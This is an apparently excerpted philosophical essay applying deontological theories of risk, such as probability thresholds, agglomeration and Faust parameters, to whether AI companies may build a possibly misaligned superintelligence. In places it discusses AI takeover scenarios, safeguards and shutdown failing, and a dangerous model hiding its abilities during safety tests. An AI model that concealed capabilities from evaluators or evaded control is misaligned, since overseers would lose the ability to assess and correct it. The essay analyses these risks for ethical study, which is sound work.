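Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, doubts that reciprocity can justify even driving. Pedestrians and cyclists do not impose the same risks on drivers that drivers impose on them, and it is hard to tell whether the different risks people impose on one another balance out. He prefers to start from two principles. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and everyone has, within limits, a right to do things that put others at risk. He includes the second because a ban on every risk would certainly take away some of the agent's freedom in order to prevent a harm that may never happen.

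So Steigleder thinks that some risks are permissible from the start, including risks of minor harm and of harm that the agent can compensate for. You may drink coffee over a borrowed book if you are careful and can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition that the author signed for the owner's grandfather. Some risks of killing a single person are also permissible from the start, if the agent can control those risks. Careful drivers who obey the rules can be confident that they will not kill a pedestrian who obeys them too, and a well-maintained gas stove does not normally explode.

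Steigleder forbids all other risks unless there is a special justification. This includes any risk of a catastrophe that would strike a great many people, even if the risk appears controllable. He puts the burden of justification on the person who takes the risk because that person can decide whether to act, while the others can only bear the consequences.

Building a possibly misaligned superintelligence is forbidden both because it could kill a great many people and because its makers could not control the risk just by being careful. Careful driving works because the car goes where the driver steers it, but nobody can yet guarantee that a superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

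Steigleder accepts that some otherwise forbidden risks can be justified. The informed consent of everyone at risk would justify them, but no AI company has it. Protecting someone's more important rights in an emergency may also justify a risk, as when a parent speeds to get a badly injured child to hospital, though Steigleder is inclined to allow this only while the parent can still control the car. He does not extend the emergency justification to practices that permanently endanger some people in order to help others.

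Steigleder's last justification may help the companies more. A risky practice may be permissible if it is the only way to prevent greater risks, and if everyone it endangers ends up with better protection for their rights. Criminal courts sometimes convict innocent people, but everyone would be less safe without courts. An AI company could argue that if careful developers stop, careless ones will build something more dangerous. But Steigleder applies this test to the options of a whole society, and governments may be able to stop all the developers by treaty even if one company is unable to stop its rivals. If so, the threat from careless rivals gives governments a reason to step in but does not excuse the companies.

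This answer is weaker if no treaty is achievable, or if enforcing one could start a major war. Steigleder prefers measures against catastrophic risks to be too strong rather than too weak, unless the measures carry catastrophic risks themselves. He also expects society to insure people against the risks it allows, but insurance could not help if everyone died.

Steigleder names no figure, but he relies on judgements that seem to need one. A driver must be "sufficiently certain" of not killing anyone, and a danger counts as a risk only if it is a "real or realistic possibility". Without the second condition, every remote chance of catastrophe would count, so his ban would cover a good deal of ordinary science and the paralysis problem would come back. Yann LeCun could say that an AI takeover is not a realistic possibility, but this would be harder to say for the 1,171 employees of AI companies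 who warned in July 2026 of "a real risk" of losing understanding or control.

### Harm that needs no special explanation

Smith comes closest to the kind of theory Nozick wanted. He imagines 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. Someone picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. If each gun has six chambers, the chance of killing him is one in 600,000, and adding enough empty guns would make it smaller than the chance of killing a neighbour by making toast. Yet a bystander may use force to stop the player but not the toast-maker.

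Nozick thought that activities like mining and running trains differ from Russian roulette because they are valuable, and that driving, unlike roulette, is a normal part of people's lives. Smith objects that making toast would be no worse if toasters were rare, and that roulette would be little better if it were a cherished custom, like the deadly village ritual in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*.

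Smith rejects McCarthy's view that the difference lies in intention, with the player intending to impose a risk and the toast-maker only foreseeing one. In Smith's example, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play the game with the revolvers. He only wants the toast, and he may even regret the danger to the sleeper, but it is still wrong for him to play. Likewise, an AI company cannot excuse itself just by saying that it only wants to make a useful product and does not want to endanger anyone, though that would be a strong defence if McCarthy were right.

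On Smith's account, the difference lies in what we would have to explain if someone died. The bullet has to be in some chamber, and finding it in this one is no stranger than finding it in any other. Likewise, the numbers 10, 7, 13, 8, 25 and 19 are very unlikely to win a lottery, but if they did, we wouldn't ask what went wrong. By contrast, if making toast started a fire that killed a neighbour, we would ask whether the wiring was faulty, how the fire spread and why nobody put it out.

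Smith calls a harm abnormal to the extent that explaining it takes something beyond the act itself. He ranks the ways the world could go by how normal they are, giving the most normal ones rank zero. The abnormality of a harm is the difference in rank between the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act and the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm. For roulette it is zero, however many revolvers there are, and for making toast it is high. Smith proposes that we have a right that others not do things for which the abnormality of our being harmed falls below some threshold. He tentatively connects this with responsibility. If making toast kills a neighbour, the faulty wiring is partly to blame, whereas the roulette player is fully responsible for a death, however improbable it was.

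On Smith's account, a harm's probability does not determine whether it is abnormal. So although some of the people building these systems put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, that does not settle whether a takeover by a misaligned AI would be abnormal. Their reasons for the estimate matter more. If MIRI is right that ordinary training can produce a system with the wrong goal, that goal is like the bullet, because it could turn up even if the system's makers had made no particular mistake. Someone who gave the 10% estimate for this reason could hardly ask afterwards how such a thing was possible.

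A company could reply that it tests and monitors its systems and can switch them off, so a takeover would require several failures at once, each of which would need explaining. Smith describes a similar case, in which a man dumps a toxic chemical in a river, but a high fence and trespassing laws keep people away from the water. If the chemical harmed anyone, we would have to explain how they got past the fence, and Smith concludes that the man may not have infringed anyone's rights. But a safeguard changes what needs explaining only if it normally works. If AI development outruns people's ability to understand or control the results, as the 1,171 employees fear, a safeguard's failure will not be surprising.

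The fence example also shows a weakness in Smith's account. A million people live downstream, and he grants that, even with the fence, there could be a 64% chance that the chemical harms at least one of them. Many people will think such a high probability matters, however odd the accident would be. A company whose system had a 10% chance of killing everyone would not be free of blame just because every route to disaster involved several surprising failures.

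Smith acknowledges that it is also difficult to decide how to describe the act. Suppose one toaster in a billion leaves the factory with a lethal fault. The faulty one has to be in some kitchen, just as the bullet has to be in some gun, so using a toaster starts to look like Russian roulette. Similarly, a company that releases an AI system could describe the act as releasing a product that has passed its safety tests, or as releasing a system whose goals nobody has been able to check. A takeover would be much more surprising under the first description than under the second.

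Smith could say that a fault in a toaster would still need explaining, because factories normally make sound ones. This reply doesn't work for superintelligence, because nobody has built one yet or knows how to check its goals. So the less flattering description seems fairer to the people at risk.

If so, a company might gain little on Smith's account by cutting the chance of a takeover from 10% to one in a million, just as the roulette player gains little by adding more revolvers. It would gain much more from a reliable way of checking a system's goals before release, because a takeover would then mean that the check had failed, which would need explaining. Still, it would be strange if the lower probability made no difference. Smith thinks that roulette with many revolvers may be better than the ordinary kind, and he notes that people could also have a second right, against risks that are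 too probable. That right could cover a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because each person would face a 10% chance of death. It would not cover the river case, where each person's chance of harm is only one in a million, and applying it would still require deciding what probability is too high.

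## Probability thresholds and risks that add up

On a threshold view, the ban on killing covers an act if its chance of killing an innocent person is above some probability, t. Below t, the ban does not apply, and people may weigh the risk against the good they hope to do. If t were 5%, the ban would cover Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers but not careful driving. It would also cover an AI company building a system that had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

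But 5% looks arbitrary, as Nozick said any such threshold would. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks what could make a 27% risk of breaking a promise perfectly acceptable and a 28% risk strictly forbidden. Part of the answer may be that the threshold is vague. Nobody knows the exact speed at which driving past a school becomes reckless, but 90 miles an hour is clearly reckless, and most people would put a 10% chance of killing everyone well above the threshold. Vagueness helps less in judging a company that sincerely estimates the chance at 0.1%. Even an exact threshold would cause problems once people took more than one risk.

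### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Michael Smith and Jackson, 2006) gives the best-known statement of the problem. As Tarsney retells the case, two skiers are skiing down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You have a rifle, and you can save each group only by shooting its skier. You accept that you should kill someone who is attacking others on purpose, but must never kill someone who endangers them unknowingly. You cannot tell whether either skier is acting on purpose.

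Let t be 5%, and suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Then you should shoot the first skier, and you should shoot the second. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so shooting both carries a 7.84% risk of killing an innocent person. That is over the threshold, so you must not shoot both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem. If you could kill both skiers with one bullet, the threshold seems to forbid that shot while allowing you to kill the same two people with two bullets.

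Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, identifies the principle that the threshold view violates. If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it should be right to do both. A bomb-disposal officer might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but set it off by cutting both. Her case is consistent with the principle, because cutting the red wire is wrong once she has cut the blue one. The principle covers the skiers because shooting one does not affect whether the other is innocent.

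Huemer argues against absolutists, who think that no amount of good can justify breaking a constraint. He prefers to give every constraint a large but finite weight and scale that weight by the probability of a breach. This view has no probability threshold, but it implies that enough good could justify any risk, and even a certain killing. People who want to keep a threshold need some other reply.

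### A budget for risk

One reply is to apply the threshold to the total risk from everything a person does. If the threshold t is 5% and you took a 4% risk by shooting the first skier, you have only about 1% left, so you may not shoot the second. Huemer thinks this sounds reasonable for a pair of acts but not for a policy. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below a thousandth of t, or one in 20,000. That is far more cautious than any real court. Yet over millions of trials it would almost certainly convict some innocent people, so a threshold on total risk would forbid the whole system.

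It is also unclear whose risks should count. If everyone shares one budget, each jury must demand more proof because of the risks earlier juries took, and the standard rises towards certainty. If each person has a separate budget, a new juror might convict on a 95% probability of guilt, while a juror who has already taken a 4% risk in another trial would need 99%.

Both results are absurd for juries. A shared budget is less absurd for AI companies, because juries try different defendants, while every company that risks a catastrophe endangers the same eight billion people. If ten companies each took an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the total chance would be 18.3%. That total would worry the people at risk even if no company had exceeded its own allowance.

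### Counting each victim separately

*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) explains how Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the threshold. They argue that constraints protect individual people, so the threshold applies to the risk that each person could object to. Each skier can object only to the 4% chance that you are killing him although he is innocent. Nobody faces the combined 7.84% chance, because the two skiers don't make up a third person. On their view, you may therefore shoot both. Their view also permits criminal courts, which are nearly certain to convict someone innocent but expose each innocent person to only a small chance of conviction.

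The reply seems to allow too much. Huemer sets the threshold at 10% and imagines a soldier in a just war who can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that they are all civilians and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Only the shooting has more than a 10% chance of killing any particular innocent person, so the threshold rules it out but permits the soldier to bomb the building or destroy a city.

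Tenenbaum gives a smaller but equally awkward counterexample. City officials tell you that if you drive your car now, you will release a virus that will almost certainly kill exactly one person, who could be anyone in the world. Each person's chance of dying is about one in seven billion. An ordinary drive to buy running shoes might expose your passenger to that much risk, and nobody would mind. But it would clearly be wrong to drive to the shop if doing so released the virus.

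In these cases someone is nearly certain to die, but each person's risk is small. The risk of human extinction is different because it is correlated, meaning that either everyone exposed to it dies or no one does. If a system has a 4% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 4% chance of dying from it. A company cannot lower that chance by spreading the risk over more people, so assessing each person's risk separately does not help excuse a dangerous release.

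The reply that works for the courts does not work for a series of AI releases either. Huemer points out that it fails when two independent risks fall on the same person, because that person then faces a combined risk of 7.84%. He grants that this may seem a minor flaw, since risks usually fall on different people. But every AI release that could cause extinction exposes the same people. A farmer who could not object to one release at 4% could object to two, so the threshold would again allow each release and forbid the pair.

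### One choice or many

Tarsney thinks a constraint applies to one choice at a time, and he denies that a series of acts must also be judged as a whole. Most people who believe in a constraint against lying would say that you must not lie today even to stop yourself from telling five equally bad lies later, which suggests that they do not add up breaches across choices. If he is right, there is nothing to say about shooting both skiers beyond the fact that each shot was permissible.

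Tarsney applies this to the single bullet too. Imagine a machine with four buttons. One sends your friend a white lie about his haircut, one steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, one does both and one does neither. Someone who presses the button that does both has made two decisions with one movement, and so has someone who kills two skiers with one bullet. But if the rifle could only kill both skiers or neither, there is only one choice, and its risk is 7.84%. Tarsney has to say that you may kill both skiers with one bullet if you could also have shot them separately, but not otherwise. He admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

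Tarsney accepts it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Suppose you may take a 1% risk of killing one innocent person in order to save ten. Then a thousand people may each do so, with different victims, although someone will almost certainly die. It seems that one person may also take all thousand risks, whether one at a time, all at once with a thousand buttons, or with one master button. But then it is hard to see why she may not press a master button that is certain to kill exactly ten people, or ten people whose names she knows, in order to save ten thousand. Anyone who accepts every step has given up absolutism. Tarsney would reject the step from a thousand separate choices to a single one.

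On this view, a company that releases a new model every year and could stop at any time makes a separate choice each year, so only the latest model's risk counts. But if the company decides on a series of models at once, as when it raises money for several generations, their total risk should count. It would be odd if the company could avoid having these risks added up by planning only one year ahead.

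Tenenbaum has a more convincing account of such cases. He imagines bringing his dog to work in a large office building where one colleague is allergic to dogs, though he does not know which one. She would be in danger only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog for a long time, which is very unlikely on any one ride. He then becomes the building's lift operator and spends all day in the lift with the dog. Each ride is as safe as before, but sooner or later something is likely to go wrong. He could call it a tragic coincidence if it happened on an occasional ride, but not if he brought the dog every day as lift operator.

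So Tenenbaum accepts that each act in a series can be permissible even when the series as a whole is not, and he does not find this paradoxical. Someone may reasonably cycle through heavy traffic to one concert but decide not to cycle to work along the same road for ten years. Taking on the whole series is an additional act, and once you know you are doing it, you cannot choose to think only about today's ride.

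Belonging to a series does not always count against an act in this way. Tenenbaum thinks that setting up a system of courts is a different kind of act from holding a trial, so different prohibitions can apply to it. He offers no formula for telling which series are like the courts and which are like the dog in the lift. But a company that keeps releasing more powerful AI systems without knowing how to check their goals is more like the lift operator. It repeatedly exposes the same people to the same kind of danger, and after a catastrophe it could hardly call the last release a coincidence.

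### Doing without a number

Tenenbaum also doubts that a threshold should be a number. Many philosophers handle risk by multiplying the value or badness of an outcome by its probability. Tenenbaum thinks this suits people who want to bring about as much good as possible, but not people who think morality forbids certain kinds of act. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, taking a 10% chance of lying need not be a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

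Tenenbaum suggests instead that killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, each with its own rule. Nobody may kill, people may endanger others only for a very significant good, and they may impose trivial risks for small goods. These kinds do not simply match ranges of probability. He says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing a few bullets at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering him.

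This makes vague boundaries easier to accept, since nobody expects an exact point at which a trivial risk becomes a danger. But probability still matters, and Tenenbaum agrees that a higher chance of killing a child can make it wrong to drive a truck across a field. So a company could not avoid the question of probability by insisting that releasing software is not the kind of act that endangers people.

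Tenenbaum's account also bears on companies that say they know their system is safe. He imagines charging children to pet a llama that he knows does not spit. Then he learns that one girl has an allergy, and llama spit would leave her in agony for life. He should no longer let her near the llama, although he has learned nothing new about it. Tenenbaum suggests that he no longer knows the llama will not spit, because the stakes are now higher. By the same reasoning, tests that are enough for a company to know that its chatbot will not insult its customers might not be enough for it to know that a superintelligence will not kill them.

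### Deriving a threshold

Some philosophers have tried to derive a threshold instead of choosing one. Tarsney uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives you at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives you a higher chance. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both tickets give you a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second gives you any chance of $2, so it dominates. Picking the first seems hard to justify.

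Suppose you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house this afternoon. You cannot remember, and you cannot reach her. Tarsney values the game at 20 and an afternoon of painting at 5. He treats keeping a promise as better than any amount of fun and breaking one as worse than any amount of boredom. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting dominates. Both options give you a 50% chance of doing at least as well as 20, but only painting gives you a chance of keeping a promise, and it guarantees at least 5. If the chance that you promised is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game gives you a 51% chance of reaching 20 and painting gives you 49%. The threshold in this simple case is 50%. It falls to 40% if there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and spoil your afternoon.

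Tarsney himself says this threshold is much too high for killing. A judge who thinks a defendant is 49% likely to be innocent should not ignore the ban on punishing innocent people. But Tarsney claims only that choosing a dominated option is irrational, not that every other option is permissible, so stricter rules may also apply. His argument therefore does not show that a chief executive may go ahead with a system he thinks has a 20% chance of killing everyone.

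The derivation also depends on counting a kept promise as a huge success. If keeping it were worth no more than an ordinary afternoon of painting, the game would still give you a 50% chance of reaching 20 and painting would give you none, so painting would not dominate. Keeping a promise is plausibly a real achievement, but most people avoid killing anyone every day without earning credit for it, so the argument may not carry over to a ban on killing. Tarsney reports that the threshold can fall close to zero when people are uncertain enough about everything else at stake, and that it is lower for more serious wrongs. This result would fit the case of AI better than a 50% threshold would, but it also makes any particular figure harder to defend.

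In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach wants a rule that always gives a verdict, permits some risks, forbids some acts that are not certain to do wrong, treats morally equivalent acts alike, and prefers the less wrongful of two acts that are otherwise equally good. He proves that no rule can do all this if it judges each act only by that act's own risks. A fixed threshold, which judges acts this way, may permit a small risk every week and still forbid the year's risks taken together, although they are the same acts under two descriptions.

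Lee-Stronach also proves that some rules can meet all his conditions. One of them ranks doing right strictly above doing good, so people first choose whatever gives them the best prospect of respecting others and consider benefits only to break ties. He concedes that under such a rule the slightest prospect of doing right outweighs any amount of good. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) illustrates how this leads back to the paralysis problem. Gary wants to drive to work but has a duty not to kill. Even the safest car is slightly more dangerous than no car, so he stays at home.

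Another rule that passes the test caps how much ordinary benefits can count. In Barrington's example, killing someone has a value of minus 10 million, and all ordinary benefits together can never be worth more than 1,000. Those benefits can't justify more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone, so the rule sets a threshold that nobody has to choose directly. The threshold falls as the number of potential victims rises. If each killing is equally bad, the limit for a risk of killing eight billion people is one in 80 trillion. Barrington made up the figures, and a company would answer that its system will save lives, which could count for far more than ordinary benefits. Even so, it makes sense that the limit should be lower when more people could die.

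The ceiling does not fully solve the agglomeration problem. Suppose two acts each bring benefits worth 800 and a one-in-15,000 chance of killing someone, which counts as a loss of about 667. Each act is worth doing alone. Together they bring a loss of about 1,333, while their benefits can count for at most 1,000. So you may do either act, but once you have done one, you may not do the other. This keeps the rule consistent, but only by giving people a budget for risk, which raises all the difficulties Huemer found in his jury case.

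Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the worth of a benefit can depend on how someone produced it. If a society gained its happiness by torturing a child, we might think the happiness itself is worth less, not just that the torture outweighs it. Similarly, a cure for cancer might justify less if a company had obtained it by risking the lives of everyone on Earth, including people who never had cancer.

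### Ignoring small chances

A threshold view also needs a rule for risks below the threshold. Many philosophers suggest treating them as zero, but Barrington argues that this creates further problems. Suppose a doctor has a vaccine that kills one patient in 100 million, and she stirs in a chemical that turns it pink and makes it a hundred times deadlier. If she ignores every risk below one in 500,000, she has no reason to prefer the original dose. In another example, Gary owns a car that is no more likely to crash than his ordinary car, but will launch all the world's nuclear missiles if it does. If the chance of a crash is small enough to ignore, he has no reason to leave the nuclear car in the garage.

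Whether a risk falls below a threshold can also depend on how people divide up the possibilities. In one example, two military commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray, and they ignore any possibility below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people inside. That possibility is above the threshold, so he may not test the missile. Doris's would hit a building with either 99 or 101 people inside, with a 0.2% chance of each, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. An AI company could unintentionally do the same thing. If it listed fifty separate ways in which its system might kill everyone, each with a 0.2% chance, it could dismiss all fifty and overlook a total risk of about 10%.

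Ignoring a risk for one purpose may mean ignoring it for every purpose. Barrington imagines that you have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is home, and he is home on only one random night a year. If you ignore the chance that he is home tonight, you may play. But you would then also have to turn down a bet that pays you a billion dollars if he is home and loses you a penny if he is out. Similarly, a company that treated catastrophe as impossible would see no point in paying for a way to shut its system down.

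Barrington would instead rule out any act whose overall risk of breaking a duty is too serious, then choose the best of the remaining acts without treating their risks as zero. This keeps a threshold but avoids much of the problem, since fifty small risks count as one large one and the nuclear car counts as worse than the ordinary car.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith returns to the idea of abnormality that he used to distinguish revolvers from toasters. On his view, people may ignore a harm if it would be abnormal, but not merely because it is improbable. For AI, it is again hard to decide whether a takeover by a misaligned system would be abnormal.

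### Spending 2% at every release

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI development, and in 2023 he put his own at 2%. As Häggström reports, Aaronson thinks that so much else threatens to wipe out humanity that the hope of AI saving us is worth a 2% risk. Häggström gives no exact figure of his own, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰, a chance so small that people exceed it whenever they cross a street, and far below the present danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he hesitates to multiply such a tiny probability by such a large loss.

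Häggström objects to applying the 2% to each new model. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably do so again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and so may the makers of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving 35 independent releases at 2% each is 0.98^35, or 49.3%, which leaves a 50.7% chance of extinction. Aaronson's 2% covers the whole of continued AI development, so this does not refute him, but it does show that a company cannot apply his figure to a single product.

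The calculation assumes that the risks from the releases are independent. They might instead all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether present training methods produce systems that turn against people once they are powerful enough. If there is a 2% chance that these methods do, the total risk stays near 2% however many models the companies release. If each release carried a 1% risk from a shared unknown and another 1% of its own, 35 releases would bring the total to about 30%. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, so nobody knows how much of the budget each release uses.

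When the risks of different releases depend on a shared unknown, a safe release is reassuring about the next only if the released model was powerful enough to reveal the danger. Häggström thinks that no model has yet caused a disaster mostly because the models have not been capable enough to fully test the companies' safety procedures. If he is right, a hundred harmless releases of weaker models are little evidence about whether the first superintelligence will be safe.

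A company could also point out that past risks do not add to the present one. If 34 models have done no harm and can no longer do any, releasing the next one exposes people to a 2% risk, not 50.7%. This is true, and it is why we don't tell a careful driver to stop after twenty years without an accident. But before the first release, people faced a 50.7% risk from the whole series, and a company that planned all 35 releases chose to impose it. People could reasonably object to that plan at the start even if they had no special complaint about the thirty-fifth release.

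### Limits for reactors and for models

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should raise nearby residents' risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%. Since an American's yearly risk of accidental death was about one in 2,000, the goal allowed an added risk of roughly one in two million a year. A 2% chance of death from a single AI release is 40,000 times as high.

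The commission also uses a guideline that a reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Risks still add up under a limit set per reactor and per year. A hundred reactors running for forty years at that rate would have a 33% chance of at least one damaged core. A society can accept this because a damaged core does not usually kill anyone, and because people can learn from one accident how to prevent the next. If each damaged core meant the end of humanity, nobody would let a hundred reactors run at that rate.

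OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, set thresholds for what a model could do, not for how likely it was to kill anyone, so they can't be compared with a limit of 2% or one in two million. Häggström describes how the company tested each model for dangerous abilities in four areas (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously) and rated each ability low, medium, high or critical. The ratings limited what the company could do with the model. Häggström adds that no amount of testing can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model clever enough to be dangerous might hide its abilities during the tests.

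The framework also did not account for risks that add up. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any of the four areas, so a model with four medium ratings was rated no more dangerous than a model with only one.

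## How much good can justify a chance of killing

A probability threshold does not depend on how much good an act would do. If the ban on killing covers a 10% chance of death, it applies whether the act would save someone five minutes or save five million lives. Most deontologists think a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake, so an AI company could accept that it endangers everyone and still reject premise 4, that the expected good does not justify the risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence could save them, each day of delay would also result in deaths.

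### When a constraint gives way

Philosophers call this moderate view threshold deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of someone who may not torture an innocent man to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. The benefit threshold, the amount of good needed to justify violating the constraint, lies somewhere in between. In the simple version, the threshold is the same for every wrong, while in the sliding-scale version it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes less good to justify stepping on a snail than on a baby.

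The choice between these versions matters for AI. Suppose that waiting five years for a safer superintelligence would lead to 310 million deaths, far above a threshold of a thousand lives, or even a million. On the simple version, the constraint would no longer apply, and a company that then compared expected deaths could take a 3% risk of killing everyone, because 3% of eight billion is 240 million. On the sliding scale, the company would need vastly more good to justify that risk, because killing everyone is a vastly greater wrong than killing one person.

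The sliding scale is more plausible than a simple threshold. If the constraint no longer applied once a thousand lives could be saved, and only totals mattered after that, someone could kill 999 people to save a thousand. The simple threshold would also be very easy to pass. Illness and accidents kill about 62 million people a year, so a scientist with a promising enough cure could always claim that the stakes were high enough to experiment on people against their will. A defender of the simple threshold could still give killing some extra weight above it, but that view is already close to a sliding scale.

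Ordinary people's judgements also fit a sliding scale fairly well. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, asked 110 people about a plan to save others from a terrorist attack by killing one or more bystanders. 27% favoured killing 99 people to save 100, while 48% favoured killing one to save two and 80% favoured killing one to save 100. In a second study, killing 100 to save 200 got about as much support as killing one to save two. People seemed to care about the ratio of people saved to people killed, rather than the net number of lives saved. This does not show that they were right, and none of the examples involved more than a few hundred lives.

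Any threshold has an awkward implication. Suppose you may kill an innocent person to save a thousand people, but only 999 are in danger. Apparently, you could put one more person in danger and then be permitted to kill the innocent person to save all thousand. Critics also say that the sliding scale is just consequentialism with extra weight on the harms that the agent does. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks a constraint differs in kind from other reasons. But weighting harms this way also means that a single number can express how strong a constraint is.

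### Multiplying the constraint by the risk

Suppose the constraint against killing gives way when an act would save a thousand lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it is natural to model this by treating a killing as a thousand times worse than letting someone die. If we multiply this weight by the probability of killing, a 1% chance of killing someone is as bad as letting ten people die, so you may take that chance to save eleven. Huemer prefers this kind of weighting to a probability threshold.

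Stricter deontologists can use similar arithmetic. Under Barrington's ceiling on ordinary benefits, a company could still answer that its system would save lives, but a ceiling can cover saved lives too. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives has a value of at most 100, while killing one person has a disvalue of 1,000. Saving lives could then never justify a certain killing, but it could justify a risk of up to 10% of killing one person. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends using expected utility theory for absolute priorities of this sort. A moderate deontologist would reject such a ceiling because it would forbid killing one person even to save the rest of humanity.

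Many deontologists distrust all such calculations, which look like consequentialism. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, thinks this distrust is unnecessary. He agrees that deontologists can't defend the calculations on the usual ground that they bring the best results in the long run. But he argues that deontology is compatible with two of the underlying ideas, that we can compare the reasons for and against an act and that a reason should count in proportion to the probability that it applies.

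To support the first idea, he imagines that you can save a national park only by setting off an explosive that might kill someone. Suppose the reason not to kill and the reason to save the park could not be compared at all. Then you could not compare saving the park with even a tiny chance of killing, because otherwise you could raise that chance step by step until the two reasons balanced. Since almost every act carries some tiny chance of killing, you could hardly ever say that one option was better than another, which would be the paralysis problem in a new form.

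Tenenbaum objects to the second idea on the grounds that a 10% chance of lying need not be a tenth as disrespectful as a lie. Lazar would count the disrespect as part of the weight of the wrong and leave the probability unchanged. For example, he thinks that a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse if she thought the victim was probably innocent than if she thought this very unlikely. This makes the method flexible enough to cover most of what deontologists believe, but also less informative. If the weight can change with the probability, we learn little from multiplying the two until someone specifies how the weight changes.

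Participants in missile experiments by Ryazanov and colleagues seemed to simply multiply the chance of killing by the number of people who would die. In one study, 616 participants judged a 1% chance of killing 100 people much like the certain killing of one person.

Lazar denies that people must always choose the option with the best total. In his view, you may turn a trolley away from ten strangers and onto two others. You may also save your son from one trolley instead of ten strangers from another. But you may not turn a trolley away from your son and onto two strangers. These judgements would be inconsistent if all reasons lay on a single scale, because your son would outweigh the ten, the ten would outweigh the two, and so your son would outweigh the two. Lazar concludes that a reason's power to excuse you from helping can differ from its power to justify harming someone.

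His rule therefore allows you to choose a worse option if every better one would require an unreasonable sacrifice from you, or would be better only because it benefits you. This could excuse a company from spending its last dollar on a cure, but not from accepting a delay that might lose it its lead. If waiting would prevent hundreds of millions of expected deaths, giving up profits is hardly an unreasonable sacrifice.

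### Permitted but not required

Enough good to justify killing may not be enough to require it. In the standard trolley case, many deontologists think you may turn the trolley onto one person to save five but may also leave it alone. Lazar and Graham (2021) defend this view in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*. They think it takes more to justify a requirement than a permission, and that a duty to kill the one would go further than a permission in treating him as being there for the sake of the others. They therefore add an exception to Lazar's rule, which is that you need not choose a better option if it would impose unreasonable burdens on other people.

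On this view, even if the benefits of superintelligence justified the risk, a company could still wait without wronging the people who died in the meantime. Lazar and Graham also suggest that outsiders may often stop someone from imposing a harm that is merely permitted, even where they could not stop someone with a duty to impose it. A government could therefore block a launch without first showing that the launch would be wrong.

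The philosopher Helen Frowe disagrees and thinks we are required to turn the trolley. The disagreement may matter less when very many lives are at stake. Lazar and Graham want their theory to allow that saving enough lives could create a duty to act. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion and the launch would almost certainly save 310 million people, they could agree with Frowe that someone ought to launch.

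### How strong the constraint is for an AI developer

The deaths in an AI catastrophe would be unintended, like those of the arms factory's neighbours, so it might take less good to justify risking them. This is the companies' best reason to think the constraint on them is fairly weak, and ordinary judgements give it some support. In the second study by Ryazanov and colleagues, 49% of participants favoured killing one person to save two when the plan required a bystander's death, compared with 80% when the story was about intercepting a missile over a field where one person was standing. But the missile story also had more detail, which Ryazanov and colleagues suggest might explain the gap.

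Some deontologists, however, think the central wrong is using people without their consent. The deaths in a catastrophe would not be a means to the company's ends. But if the company can find out how a system behaves only by releasing it, it may still be using the public, because exposing people is its means of finding out. A doctor who tests a drug on patients without their consent uses them even if she expects them all to recover. The company could reply that it would gladly learn the same thing in a laboratory. This reply works for minor faults that a laboratory could have found, but not for a danger that the company knows its laboratory cannot rule out.

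A company could also argue that the AI system, not the company, would do the killing. Some deontologists distinguish between causing a death and enabling someone else to cause it. If terrorists would otherwise kill your family, these deontologists would let you drive the terrorists to a place where they will kill a policeman, but would not let you kill the policeman yourself. If a superintelligence were an agent with plans of its own, the company might be in the driver's position.

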